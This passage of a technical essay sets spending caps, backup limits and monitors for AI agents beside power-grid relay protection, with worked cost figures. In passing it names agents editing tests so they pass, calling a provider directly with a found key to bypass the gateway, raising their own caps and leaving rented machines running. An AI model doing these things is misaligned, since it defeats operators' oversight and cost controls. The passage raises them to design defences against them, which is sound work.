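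That number of turns has to be fairly large. Bai and colleagues divided the runs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, into phases and found that the agent spent 40 percent of its rounds on setup and exploration before starting its main work on the fix. A check that counts only passing tests would show no progress during that time. The measure of progress should also come from outside the agent, because an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing anything. A task like market research may have no good measure, in which case the cost cap has to be the main safeguard.

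These signals are most useful when combined with cost. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are runaways, and a low cap with a 1 percent nuisance rate flags all 10 along with 100 healthy runs. The repetition test then flags 9 of those 10 runaways and 5 of those 100 healthy runs. If the program stops only the runs flagged by both tests, 9 of its 14 stops are correct, compared with 10 of 110 for the low cap alone. The tenth runaway continues until it reaches a higher cap that applies regardless of repetition.

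The 5 percent in this example has to be measured on expensive healthy runs. These repeat themselves more than cheap ones, so a rate measured on ordinary runs would make the combination look better than it is.

### Whether caps should be on by default

All of this helps only people who set a cap. Willison argues that services that charge by use should have a hard cap on by default, which customers could remove by ticking a clearly worded box accepting responsibility for the charges. He reasons that coding agents make it easy to start things that cost money, and that a customer who is asleep won't see a warning email sent at midnight.

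The main objection to a hard spending limit is that a business doesn't want its website to fail because it has used up a budget. Willison expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He supports this with stories of people who avoid AWS or have lost money there, but gives no figures.

Whether an outage or a large bill is worse depends on the customer. A shop that earns $5,000 an hour loses more from a three-hour outage than from a $10,000 bill, while for a student with a hobby project the bill is far worse. The opt-out deals with much of this difference, because a default mainly affects people who never look at the billing settings. A company with a busy website probably has somebody who reads them, whereas the student may not know they exist.

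The objection is about applications that customers use. An agent that fixes bugs overnight can stop without any customer noticing, so a company could remove the default cap from its website but keep it on its agents, as long as the two have separate accounts or projects.

The default amount is harder to choose. A provider knows nothing about a new customer's normal spending, so any default will be too low for some and too high for others. If it is too low for many, people will learn to tick the box as soon as they open an account, and the default will protect nobody. A modest cap for new accounts, with a prompt to choose a new figure after a month of use, would avoid most of this problem.

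Willison's proposal seems right for personal accounts and for agents. A default cap is harder to defend for a live service with paying customers, and the owner should have to make an explicit choice about the cap at launch.

### Caps that go out of date

A well-chosen cap can become too low over time, because agents take on longer tasks as models improve. The research organisation METR tracks the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has been growing rapidly.

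If the median cost of a healthy run doubled, a cap that used to stop one healthy run in 1,000 would stop more than one in five. Costs probably rise more slowly than task length, because people don't always give an agent the longest task it can manage, and prices per token may fall. But even if costs doubled only once a year, nuisance trips would be about six times as common after three months.

An operator can deal with this by resetting the cap every month to a multiple of the recent median. Grid engineers do something similar when they tie a relay's pickup to the rating of the line. However, a cap that follows recent spending also rises when the spending is waste. If agents gradually repeat themselves more, the median and the cap rise together and nothing trips. The automatic adjustment therefore needs a fixed ceiling that only a person can raise, after checking what the extra money has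 bought.

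## Ordering the limits so that the nearest acts first

Even a well-chosen cap on one run does little to protect the rest of the team if the team's cap trips first. Power engineers face the same problem with relays in series. Their solution, called grading, can be based on current, time, or both.

### Three ways to grade relays

Grading by current gives each relay a different pickup. It works when something between two relays, such as a transformer, limits the current that reaches a distant fault. In an example from Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*, a fault beyond a transformer draws 2,200 amperes, while one on the cable feeding the transformer draws at least 5,250. A relay on the cable with a pickup of 2,860 amperes therefore responds to the cable fault but not to the one beyond the transformer, which another relay handles.

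The method fails if only a short cable separates the relays. Faults just before and just after a breaker may produce currents that differ by 0.1 percent, which is too little to tell the faults apart.

Grading by time gives each relay a longer delay than the next one further from the power source. Electrical Engineering Portal describes a line with four relays, where the one furthest from the source acts after 0.2 seconds and each relay closer to the source waits 0.3 seconds longer than the one before it. A fault beside the source therefore lasts 1.1 seconds.

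Inverse-time relays combine the two methods. Schneider Electric advises engineers to use the same type of curve for relays in series where possible, and never to set a higher pickup on the relay further from the source than on the one nearer to it.

The advice about matching curves also applies to spending limits. If a run has a $15 cap and its team has an $85 cap, and both start from zero, a single runaway reaches the $15 cap first however fast it spends. But suppose the team instead has a token bucket that holds $10 and refills at $2 an hour. As calculated earlier, the $15 cap acts before that bucket only if the run spends less than $6 an hour. A faster runaway empties the bucket first and stops the whole team.

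### What the margin between relays covers

Two relays in series need a gap between their operating times, typically 0.2 to 0.5 seconds according to JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos. Schneider Electric lists five things that the gap has to cover:

- the time the lower breaker takes to interrupt the current
- timing errors in the relays
- overshoot, which occurs when a relay keeps moving towards a trip after the current has stopped
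- errors in the transformers that scale the current down for the relays
- a final safety margin.

Durand gives figures for this margin in older relays with a spinning disc. It includes 0.08 seconds for the breaker to open, 0.10 for the disc to coast and 0.12 for errors, a total of 0.30 seconds. If nobody has tested the relays after setting them by hand, the allowance for errors rises to 0.22 and the total to 0.40. A modern upper relay has no disc, so 0.2 seconds is enough.

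Some of these errors grow with the relay's operating time. Schneider Electric therefore recommends a margin with a variable part and a fixed part:

```
margin = t × (2E + C)/100 + breaker time + overshoot + safety margin
```

Here *t* is the lower relay's operating time, *E* is its timing error in percent, and *C* is the current transformers' error in percent. For an old relay with *t* = 0.5 seconds, *E* = 7.5 and *C* = 10, the variable part is 0.125 seconds and the whole margin is 0.375 seconds. With faster equipment, the margin can be as low as 0.24 seconds. A fixed margin of 0.4 seconds can be too short for weak faults, because a relay that should take six seconds may be 0.45 seconds late and still meet the standard.

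The time gap between two inverse curves also changes with the current. In one of Durand's examples, it shrinks from 0.2 seconds at 10,000 amperes to 0.06 seconds at 20,000, so engineers have to check the order over the whole range of possible fault currents.

### The margin between two spending limits

For caps on total spending, the margin is an amount of money. Adapting the engineers' list gives a rough formula:

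```
overshoot = calls in progress × maximum cost per call
          + meter delay × spending rate
          + estimation error

upper limit >= lower limit + overshoot
```

The first term covers calls that are already running when the limit acts. Reserving the worst case before each call removes it.

Suppose a team has five agents. Each has a $15 cap and can have four calls in progress, each costing up to $0.50. An agent that has spent just under $15 may still have four calls running, so its spending can reach $17, and the team's can reach $85. A team cap of $85 or more therefore never acts before the agents' own caps, provided every spending count starts at zero.

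If the team is spending $60 an hour and its count is ten minutes late, the team spends another $10 before its cap takes effect. Up to 20 calls may also be in progress then, adding up to $10 more.

| Limit | Set at | Possible overshoot | Lowest safe setting for the next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | $15 | $2 for calls in progress | $17 for each run, or $85 for five |
| Team | $85 | $10 for meter delay, $10 for calls in progress | $105 for each team |

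The $105 figure is conservative. At $60 an hour, the team completes only two $0.50 calls a minute, so it would have 20 in progress only if each call took about ten minutes.

A delay in the account's own meter doesn't change the order in which the limits act, because it only makes the account cap act later. The delay costs money only if the account cap is needed.

Estimation errors matter most when two limits count spending differently. Suppose the company gets a 20 percent discount, and the agents' caps use the discounted price while the team's cap uses list prices, as Google's spend caps do. If four agents each overshoot to $17, their real spending is $68, but the team's count reaches $85. That would trip the team's cap, even though the margin looked sufficient.

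Relay margins add up only along a single path, so a relay above 20 branches needs no more delay than one above two, as long as the slowest branch relay is the same. A team cap, however, must rise by $17 for each agent that might run away at the same time. For 50 agents, a team cap that never acts before the limits below it would have to be $850, which is very loose if a normal run costs $4.

### A lower team cap

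The operator could instead set the five-agent team's cap at $40, twice its normal total of $20.

The team's $40 cap reduces the worst-case loss. If a broken tool sends all five agents into retry loops, the cap trips at $40. With 20 calls in progress, the final cost is at most $50 instead of $85, assuming the meter is up to date.

The lower cap still works properly with one runaway, which spends $17 while the four healthy agents together spend $16, for a total of $33. Two runaways would bring the total to $46, which would trip the team's cap and might stop three healthy agents. The cap could also trip without a runaway if the tasks were unusually hard and each run cost $8.

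If one run in 1,000 is a runaway and failures are independent, two or more of five agents run away together only about once in 100,000 batches. Simultaneous failures that share a cause are much more common, but if all the agents depend on the same broken tool, stopping the whole team is probably right.

For five agents, the lower cap saves at most $35. If stopping a healthy run costs $50 in lost work and staff time, a single trip that stops three healthy runs costs $150. The $85 cap therefore looks better unless shared failures are frequent.

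The calculation changes for a large team. Fifty agents normally spend $200, so a cap at twice that amount would be $400. Fifteen simultaneous runaways would stay under it, because they would spend $255 and the other 35 agents $140, for a total of $395. Sixteen independent runaways are so unlikely that the cap would trip almost only for a shared failure or an unusually expensive day. The cap is also less than half of the $850 that all fifty agents would spend if they ran away together.

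### How the order wears off

A daily team budget loses selectivity as it runs down, as the earlier example of a runaway agent at 4 p.m. showed. We can tell from the margin how early this happens.

A lone agent needs $17 of room under the team's $85 cap for its own limit to act first, so the order fails once the team has spent more than $68. At $75, for example, a single runaway with a fresh $15 allowance trips the team's cap before its own. Five new agents starting together need the full $85, so the order fails if the team has already spent anything.

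Doubling the team's cap to $170 only postpones the problem until the team has spent $153. It is better to set aside $17 for each run before it starts and return whatever the run doesn't use, so that the team's cap can't interrupt a run in progress. When less than $17 is left, the program doesn't start a new run.

Reserving these shares leaves some money unused at the end of the day. If healthy runs cost $4 each and happen one after another, the team can complete 18 runs with $13 left over, instead of the 21 it could complete without the reserved shares. Starting three fewer runs is usually better than interrupting several that are half finished.

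### Dividing the budget among agents

Ye and Tan build this idea into Agent Contracts, their system of formal resource limits. Under its conservation rule, the agents' total consumption must not exceed the system's budget for any resource. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it gives its workers must total no more than its own.

They suggest dividing the money equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or by letting agents request amounts. They also recommend holding back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent, and returning unused money to a common pool. In the five-agent example, holding back $10 of the $85, or about 12 percent, leaves $15 for each agent. The reserve would also cover a $2 overshoot by each agent.

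Ye and Tan tested the conservation rule on 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent gathered material, another analysed it and a third wrote a report, within a combined budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan found no violations, which is unsurprising because the software checked the sum of the budgets when it handed them out.

In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan count this as a success for enforcement, but the overshoot of 16,000 tokens was more than a 15 percent reserve would have covered. If the other two agents had been allotted the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the total would have reached 116,000. Total spending can exceed the overall limit even when the individual budgets fit within it, unless there is also enough room for overshoot.

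The same work has a clearer example of limits acting in the right order. One agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. Ye and Tan gave one group of runs a 50,000-token cap, a three-round limit, and regular messages about the remaining budget. The comparison group had six rounds and no token cap. The limited runs averaged 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for the comparison group. They solved 52.9 percent of the problems, compared with 60.0 percent, but this difference in problems solved could be due to chance.

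The saving must have come from the round limit and the messages, not the token cap, because the variance that Ye and Tan report for the limited runs is too small for any of them to have come near 50,000 tokens. The cap stayed in reserve, as a backup should.

Programs can keep the budgets of parent and child agents consistent in different ways. In Zhang's system, every charge counts against the agent that incurs it and all its ancestors. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring agents' interactions, deducts the child's allowance from the parent's budget when the parent delegates, so another child can't spend that money first.

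That subtraction needs checking too. An early version of the *Concordat* software accepted negative amounts, so a parent could give a child minus $10 and end up with $10 more. A later version fixed this.

### Shared money and separate shares

In Khan's race, described earlier, three agents with a shared budget overspent in all 30 trials without a lock and in none with one.

Khan also varied the size of the budget. The unprotected agents spent $0.00069 between them, so they went over only when the budget was smaller than that. A developer who tests such a program with a generous budget would therefore see nothing wrong. (Khan built the race deliberately, so 30 out of 30 doesn't show how often it happens in practice.)

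Separate shares also prevented overspending, but they could block every agent. Khan divided $0.00060 equally among three agents, giving each $0.00020. Each call needed a reservation of $0.00031, so no agent could make a call. The locked shared budget had allowed one call. When Khan raised the total to $0.00100, each share was large enough and all three agents finished, again without overspending.

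Equal shares therefore work well when each comfortably covers a whole task. When money is tight, a shared pool wastes less of it, but the order in which agents ask then decides which of them can work. When Khan ran four agents on a shared five-cent budget, the total stayed within budget, but the agents completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls.

A compromise is to give each kind of work its own pool. The company could put three agents that fix customers' problems under a $51 cap and two experimental agents under a $34 cap. A runaway experiment could then stop at most one other agent. But agents in one pool couldn't use money left in the other unless somebody moved it.

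### A team limit on the spending rate

A team limit based on the spending rate avoids most of the depletion problem, because its allowance comes back during the day.

Suppose the team's token bucket refills at $20 an hour, and its healthy agents together spend no more than that. A runaway agent can spend $17 before its own cap stops it. The refill covers the healthy agents, so a full $17 bucket is enough to keep one runaway from tripping the team's limit, however fast it spends. If two agents run away at the same time, the bucket needs to hold $34.

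If the healthy agents spend $10 an hour, an empty $17 bucket refills in 1.7 hours, whereas an exhausted daily cap would not reset until midnight.

The bucket still allows about $480 a day, so the team also needs a cap on its total daily spending. That cap can be well above normal spending because the bucket stops fast runaways. The team cap then acts before the bucket only on days when the team's spending comes close to the cap.

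### Letting the lower limit signal the upper one

Electrical engineers can also shorten the upper breaker's delay by connecting the breakers with a signal wire. Eaton's *Zone Selective Interlocking* (2018) explains how this works:

1. A breaker that detects a fault below it sends a signal to the breaker above.
2. If the upper breaker receives the signal, it waits for its normal delay. It trips only if the fault is still there at the end.
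3. If the upper breaker detects a fault but receives no signal, the fault must lie between the two breakers. The upper breaker trips immediately.

In Eaton's example, a fault between two breakers lasts 75 milliseconds instead of 300. The heat that could burn a nearby worker falls from 13.8 to 2.1 calories per square centimetre.

Agent limits could use the same method, though it is untested there. Suppose a team limit trips when spending exceeds $40 an hour, but normally waits 20 minutes so that an agent's own cap can act first. A single agent that spends $60 an hour reaches its $15 cap after 15 minutes. Its monitor signals the team limit as soon as the spending rate looks abnormal, so the team limit waits and the other agents keep working.

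Suppose one agent has started 60 others, and each spends a normal-looking $5 an hour. Together they spend $300 an hour, but none of their monitors sends a signal. No lower limit will stop them, just as no downstream breaker can clear a fault between it and the next breaker upstream. Because the team limit receives no signal, it acts immediately instead of waiting 20 minutes, which saves the $100 the agents would have spent in that time.

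However, healthy agents can also spend quickly without sending signals. The healthy agent in the earlier example spent $6 in its first ten minutes reading a large codebase. If five such agents start together, they spend at a rate of $180 an hour and send no signals. The team limit would need some allowance for this, such as a bucket that holds more than $30.

The scheme also fails if some agents can't send signals. Without a signal, the team limit would respond to an ordinary runaway as if no lower limit could stop it, and would stop everybody. Eaton describes the same problem with older breakers and solves it with a short wire that feeds the breaker's own signal back into its input, so that the breaker always waits. A team limit could also always wait when the spending comes from agents that don't send signals. This requires the team limit to have a delay, and Schneider Electric's *Zone-selective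 Interlocking* warns that setting the delay to zero removes selectivity altogether.

Interlocking is useful for limits on the spending rate, but limits on total spending still need reserved shares. When a branch breaker opens, the fault current stops, so the upper breaker no longer needs to trip. When a run's cap stops a runaway, the team's spending rate falls in the same way, but the money already spent still counts toward the team's total. If that total has passed $85 in the meantime, the team's limit will trip anyway, and waiting will only have delayed it.

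A gateway that records which run made each call can block one run and let the others continue, whereas an ordinary upstream breaker can only cut off everything below it. When the team's remaining money falls below $17, the gateway could pause the run with the most suspicious behaviour, even if another run has spent more.

### When agents share a rate limit

Even if all the spending caps are in the right order, one agent can still stop the others by using up the provider's rate limit, which the agents usually share.

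Suppose an account allows 500,000 new input tokens a minute, and five healthy agents use 40,000 each, or 200,000 in total. Then one of them starts making calls as fast as it can. If the provider uses a simple token bucket, it accepts a request only when the bucket holds enough tokens for it. If the runaway agent sends a 5,000-token request every time that many tokens become available, it gets a request accepted about every 0.6 seconds. A healthy agent's 40,000-token request needs almost five seconds of refill, so the bucket may never hold enough tokens for it.

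Healthy agents may be worse off for behaving correctly, because after a refusal they wait as long as the provider suggests, while the runaway agent retries immediately and takes the tokens.

At $3 per million input tokens, the runaway agent spends at most $1.50 a minute, ignoring output, so its $15 cap takes ten minutes to stop it. The shared rate limit, which was supposed to act after the cap, acts within seconds, and the other four agents may get almost nothing done until the cap stops the runaway.

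This example is a calculation, not a recorded outage. The closest measured case is Khan's four agents, but they shared a fixed sum of money rather than a rate limit, and none of them was a runaway.

The remedy is to give each agent its own rate limit below the shared one. Four healthy agents need 160,000 tokens a minute, so an individual limit of 340,000 leaves enough for them if the fifth runs away. To withstand two runaways, the individual limit can be at most 190,000. A limit of 100,000 protects the healthy agents however many others run away, but it also slows a healthy agent with a large job even when the rest of the shared allowance is unused.

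With a limit of 190,000 tokens a minute, the runaway agent takes about 26 minutes instead of ten to reach its $15 cap, but the other agents can work normally in the meantime.

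## What stops the agent when the first limit fails

Putting the limits in the right order helps only if the one nearest the agent works. If an update to the agent's software has disabled its $15 cap, a runaway agent keeps spending until another limit stops it, and that limit may stop other agents too. Power engineers prepare for this with several kinds of backup, which cover different failures.

### Local backup, breaker failure and remote backup

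A relay at a substation may fail to detect a fault, or its breaker may fail to open.

Local backup is a second relay at the same substation. According to PAC Basics, it usually measures from a separate core of the current transformer but operates the same breaker. It needs little or no extra delay and disconnects no more than the first relay would have, but it can't clear the fault if the breaker jams.

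Breaker-failure protection covers a jammed breaker. In the basic scheme described by Xue and Thakhar in *Review of The Breaker Failure Protection Practices in Utilities*, a timer starts when the relay sends its trip signal. If the breaker hasn't isolated the fault when the timer ends, all the adjacent breakers trip, which also cuts off whatever else they supply. The timer has to allow for the breaker's normal opening time, which Stolp puts at two cycles of the alternating current, or 1/30 of a second, for the fastest modern types. If confirming that the current has stopped takes one more cycle and the engineer adds a two-cycle margin, the timer runs for five cycles, or 1/12 of a second.

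Remote backup is a relay and breaker at the next substation towards the power source. It works even if the first substation has lost the battery that powers its relays. Like the feeder breaker in the earlier example, it has to wait longest and blacks out a larger area.

For these reasons, GE Vernova (2025) treats even a correct backup trip as a possible loss of security. It proposes duplicating parts of the primary protection so that no single failure disables it and the backup rarely has to act.

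Agent limits can follow the same pattern:

| Power system | Agent counterpart | How it stops the spending | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local backup | A second counter in the agent program | Ends the loop | Nothing |
| Remote backup | A gateway with its own meter | Refuses the agent's calls | Other runs, unless the gateway can tell runs apart |
| Breaker-failure protection | Revocation of the key or account when the agent ignores a stop order | The provider rejects every call | Everything that uses the key or account |

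The order differs in that breaker-failure protection usually acts before remote backup, whereas an operator would normally revoke a key only if the gateway had also failed to block the run.

Revocation also needs a timer, set according to what the monitor checks. After a stop order, a program that is working correctly may finish its current calls but starts no new ones. If the provider's log shows new calls ten seconds after the order, the monitor can revoke the key immediately. A monitor that checks only the bill must wait until the longest call has finished and its cost has appeared. If calls take up to a minute and the bill is ten minutes late, it has to wait 11 minutes. At the accounting agent's $830 a minute, waiting ten seconds costs about $140 and waiting 11 minutes costs more than $9,000.

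Revocation also does less damage if every agent has its own key. If five agents share one, revoking it stops all five.

### How limits fail without anybody noticing

*Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, a study from Virginia Tech, is about failures that remain undetected until another event exposes them. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021) give an example from older relays in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*. The timer that delays a backup relay can stick in the closed position. Nothing happens until a neighbouring line has a fault. The backup relay then trips at once instead of waiting and takes a healthy line out of service.

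Agent limits can fail in the same way, because a broken cap looks the same as one that no run has reached. Khan's catalogue contains several examples.

Some frameworks accepted a setting but silently dropped it before it reached the provider. In one case, a user wanted to turn off retries after a timeout, but the framework ignored the maximum-retries setting. If a framework dropped an output cap the same way, each call could produce output up to the model's own maximum.

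Mastra, another framework, had a component called TokenLimiter that didn't run on every turn of the agent's loop. Even if the limiter's logic was correct, it could miss the turn on which the prompt became too long.

The meter can also fail. Khan cites four reports of missing or wrong usage figures in the Pydantic AI framework. Figures can also go missing when a program cancels a response while the provider is still sending it, because the final message, which contains the token count, may never arrive. The customer then pays for tokens that the program hasn't counted.

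A step cap can also fail because the agent never reaches it. When Khan ran CrewAI with a Llama model, the model kept producing malformed tool calls. All ten runs ended in errors when CrewAI's internal retries ran out, before reaching the step cap of five iterations. Without the retry limit, the step cap might never have stopped them.

In one of Khan's comparisons, Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts was unusable in all 90 attempts after an update renamed its budget settings. Such an obvious failure is annoying, but a limit that fails to start is much safer than one that starts and does nothing.

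### Making the backup independent

These failures show why a second counter in the same program is a weak backup. If both counters read the provider's usage report, both miss any call the report leaves out. A gateway can avoid this by estimating tokens from the text that passes through it, then checking its total against the provider's bill.

Both counters also depend on the program to stop, because they can only signal that the budget has run out. If the program treats "budget exceeded" as an error to retry, neither counter stops the calls. A gateway can refuse them whatever the program does.

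A gateway works only if the agent can't bypass it. An agent that finds the provider's key in a configuration file can call the provider directly. The gateway should hold the only copy of that key and give the agent a separate key that works only at the gateway. The monitor that revokes keys needs its own credential, which the agent can't read or use.

The monitor also mustn't depend on anything a runaway agent can use up. Stolp notes that relays and breakers run on batteries so they keep working in a power cut, and that power companies prefer at least three separate communication systems. Some monitors use a language model to check whether a run looks stuck. If that model shares a rate limit with the agent, a runaway that exhausts the limit also disables the monitor.

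Finally, the agent must not be able to change its own limits. An agent with command-line access might raise its cap without bad intent, just to fix a "budget exceeded" error. In Khan's library, any code that can call the function for creating budgets can give itself a new one, so Khan lets only an approved list of files call that function. Even then, a typical project relies on more than 100 outside packages, and Khan warns that any of them could in principle forge a budget. None of this code can reach a cap on the provider's servers, and Khan recommends one as the outermost limit.

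An agent's two limits may not need to come from different companies. For relays, Barnes and colleagues recommend buying both from the same maker. Different makers often buy their components from the same suppliers, and the aviation industry has built very reliable systems from identical parts. More importantly, two kinds of relay take more work to configure, so engineers are more likely to get a setting wrong.

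The point about settings applies to agents too, but the case for identical parts is weaker. A spare copy protects against wear, but software fails mostly because of bugs and wrong settings, and two copies of one counter contain the same bug. Varying what the limits measure probably makes more sense than varying the brand. For example, an operator could combine a dollar cap in the program with a limit on calls at the gateway.

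### What a second limit is worth

Suppose each of two limits fails on one runaway in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one in 10,000. If a share *s* of each limit's failures has a cause that disables both, the chance that both fail is

```
s × 0.01 + ((1 − s) × 0.01)²
```

| Failures with a shared cause | Both limits fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
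| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If 10 percent of failures have a shared cause, both limits are about ten times more likely to fail together than multiplying their individual failure probabilities suggests. Adding a third limit that the same cause can disable only reduces the chance of total failure from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999. Reducing the share of failures with a shared cause from 10 percent to 1 percent would cut the original pair's chance of failure by more than a factor of five.

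Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a month, one in 1,000 is a runaway, and each runaway that escapes every limit costs $10,000. The company then has 120 runaways a year. With one limit, an average of 1.2 escape each year, costing $12,000. Adding a backup that shares 10 percent of the first limit's causes of failure reduces the expected annual loss to about $1,300, saving about $10,700.

False trips reduce that saving. If the backup stops three healthy runs by mistake once a month, and each stopped run costs the $50 assumed earlier, the company loses $1,800 a year and the backup is still well worth having. If this happens twice a week, the company loses $15,600 a year and would be better off without the backup.

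### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains how backup relays helped it spread.

The relays in question were of the type that divides voltage by current. The ratio also indicates how far away a fault is, so each relay has three zones:

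- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 percent of the relay's own line and trips without delay.
- Zone 2 reaches slightly past the end of the line and trips after a short delay.
- Zone 3 reaches much further, as remote backup for other lines, and waits one to two seconds.

That afternoon several lines in northern Ohio had failed after touching untrimmed trees, and their current had shifted to the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped a major line, Sammis-Star, although there was no fault. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating while the voltage was low, and the relay, working as designed, could not distinguish this from a distant short circuit.

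Within the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way. Some of them had zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach as far as zone 3, with no deliberate delay. Each trip pushed more current onto other lines. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

The task force concluded that these relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it. Without the trips, the overloaded lines might have lasted up to 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something and short-circuiting. Another Ohio line had carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for 20 minutes. The extra time might have let operators deliberately disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest. Many regions avoid zone 3 relays on their high-voltage lines because of this risk.

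*Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* cites a study that found relays were involved in 75 percent of the major disturbances reported from 1984 to 1988, though they did not necessarily cause them. PSERC (2002), a university research centre for power systems, argues that relay designs favour dependability at the expense of security across the whole grid. Wang and Thorp (2000) similarly argue in *Enhancing Reliability of Power Protection Systems Economically in the Post-Restructuring Era* that redundancy protects individual pieces of equipment but can help a disturbance spread.

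An account limit that measures only spending could trip wrongly, as the relay on Sammis-Star did. Suppose an account's spending is normally $60 an hour and its limit trips at $200. Before a product launch, twelve teams each spend $20 an hour, for a total of $240. None of their agents is a runaway, but the limit stops them all. A delay of a few minutes wouldn't help, because the teams keep spending at that rate all afternoon.

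Stopping an agent doesn't usually overload anything else, but it can if software moves the agent's work elsewhere. Suppose three teams each have a daily cap of $100 and expect to spend $90. A false trip stops one team at $40, and a scheduler divides that team's remaining $50 of work equally between the other two. Each now needs $115, so both reach their caps before they finish. A scheduler therefore shouldn't automatically reroute work that a spending limit has stopped.

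One way to reduce false trips is to require agreement. Barnes and colleagues describe a supervisory device with contacts in series with the relay's, so that the breaker opens only if both agree. The price is that either device can then block a necessary trip. If each device misses one runaway in 100 and falsely trips on one busy day in 100, and their errors are independent, the choices are:

| Rule | Runaways missed | Busy days with a false trip |
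|---|---|---|
| Either of two can trip | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Both of two must agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two of three must agree | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |

For a single run, the first rule is usually good enough, because a false trip stops only one task. An account limit stops everything, so the two-of-three rule suits it better. The limit could trip on any two of high total spending, a sudden rise in the number of agents, and many identical calls.

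### Testing a limit before it is needed

A hidden failure lasts until a test or a runaway agent exposes it, so a limit's reliability depends heavily on how often somebody tests it. Suppose a limit breaks at random once every two years on average, each test detects the failure, and somebody fixes it immediately.

| Time between tests | Share of the time that the limit is broken |
|---|---|
| A year | 21% |
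| A month | 2% |
| A week | 0.5% |

To achieve the failure rate of one in 100 assumed earlier, the operator would have to test this limit about every two weeks.

The test has to cover the whole path from measuring the agent's spending to stopping the agent. Digital relays test themselves, but Barnes and colleagues point out that these tests can't detect wrong settings or faults in the circuits that bring in measurements or send out trip signals. The usual test of a budget counter has the same weakness. It gives the counter an invented total and checks that the counter returns "refuse". It would pass even if the provider's usage reports were incomplete, the framework dropped the setting, or the limiter didn't run on every turn.

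A better test uses a real agent and a small amount of money:

1. Give a test agent its own project and key and a cap of two cents, the amount in several of Khan's tests. Make it repeat a failing call.
2. When the cap acts, find the last call that the provider accepted, and compare the provider's record of the cost with the cap.
3. Turn off the nearest limit and repeat the test, so that the next one has to act. Continue outwards until only the revocation of the key is left.
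4. After each trip, let the agent keep trying for a while, and check the bill again once the delayed charges have arrived.
5. Restore every setting and compare it with a saved copy.

The test passes only if the spending stopped. A log entry that reads "budget exceeded, run ended" doesn't prove that, because the agent's subagents may still be running or another program may have restarted the run. Proof comes from the provider's records, which should show no new calls after the trip except those the limit was expected to allow. For a revoked key, the test also measures how long the provider keeps accepting it, which the operator needs to estimate the overshoot.

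One successful test is weak evidence of how often a limit fails. The operator needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100. At two cents each, 300 tests cost about $6, but running the same test 300 times mostly repeats one observation. The operator should therefore vary the tests to include cancelled responses, parallel calls, subagents and missing usage figures. Outer limits are more expensive to test, since AWS, for example, doesn't allow a spend limit below $20.

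Testing for false trips is also worthwhile. An operator can replay the calls from the busiest legitimate day at twice the volume against a free stand-in for the model. If the account limit trips, it could also block legitimate traffic during a product launch, much as the relay on the Sammis-Star line tripped under heavy load when there was no fault.

Tests can themselves cause failures. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that maintenance becomes the main source of hidden failures in digital relays, because a technician may forget to restore the original settings. Wang and Thorp quote a report of a similar lapse in New York in April 1995, in which somebody had left metal shorting bars on a test block and a relay reacted as if a breaker had failed. Several breakers opened at one station, and a signal from there opened more at another. Restoring the settings after a test is therefore as important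 as the test itself, and a program that compares them with the saved copy is more reliable than memory.

Between tests, a constant signal can reveal some failures. Barnes and colleagues compare two ways for the relays at either end of a line to keep each other from tripping unnecessarily. In one, a relay sends a blocking signal only when it detects a fault outside the line. If the link between the relays is broken, nobody finds out until that moment, and the line trips when it shouldn't. In the other, the relays send a tone all the time, so a broken link shows up immediately.

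An agent's counter could likewise report its total to the gateway every minute, even when the total hasn't changed. If the reports stop while the agent is still making calls, the counter has probably failed. If they continue but fall well below the gateway's own count, the counter is missing some usage. Either way, somebody can repair the counter before a runaway agent reaches the cap.

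## Spending that no limit sees, and harm that costs little

Even when an agent's counter matches the gateway's, both can miss some spending. If the agent rents a server, for example, the rent doesn't appear in a token count.

### Zones of protection and a coverage check

To avoid leaving equipment unprotected, power engineers divide the network into overlapping zones. A zone is a piece of equipment, such as a transformer or a line, together with its relay and the breakers that can isolate it. (For the relays in the 2003 blackout, "zone" meant a distance along a line.) Neighbouring zones overlap at the breaker between them. Each zone's relay measures the current on the far side of that breaker, so both relays detect a short circuit inside it. Both zones then lose power, which is more than necessary, but without the overlap there would be a spot where no relay responded to a fault.

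Some substations measure the current on only one side of the breaker. If a line has a supply at each end and a fault occurs between the breaker and the measuring point, the substation's relay detects the fault and opens the breaker, but the far end of the line keeps feeding the fault. The protection therefore has to open a breaker that cuts off the current, as well as detect the fault.

Operators can use the same reasoning to check an agent for coverage gaps. They list every way the agent can spend money and note which meter counts that spending and what stops it. Any item without a meter or a stop is a gap.

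| Way to spend | Meter | Stop | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls through the gateway | Gateway's token count | Gateway refuses the calls | The count omits hidden reasoning |
| Model calls with another key | Provider's record for that key | Cap on the key, or revocation | Nobody has linked the key to the run |
| Rented machines | Cloud provider's log of launches | Quota or permission rule, then deletion | The machines outlive the agent |
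| Storage and data transfer | Cloud usage statistics | Deletion, or a blocked connection | The cost appears a day late |
| Paid tools, such as a search service | Seller's usage record | Prepaid balance without automatic refill | The limit counts calls but ignores their price |
| Scheduled jobs and background programs | List of jobs and running programs | Deletion of the job or the whole machine | Every new run gets a fresh budget |
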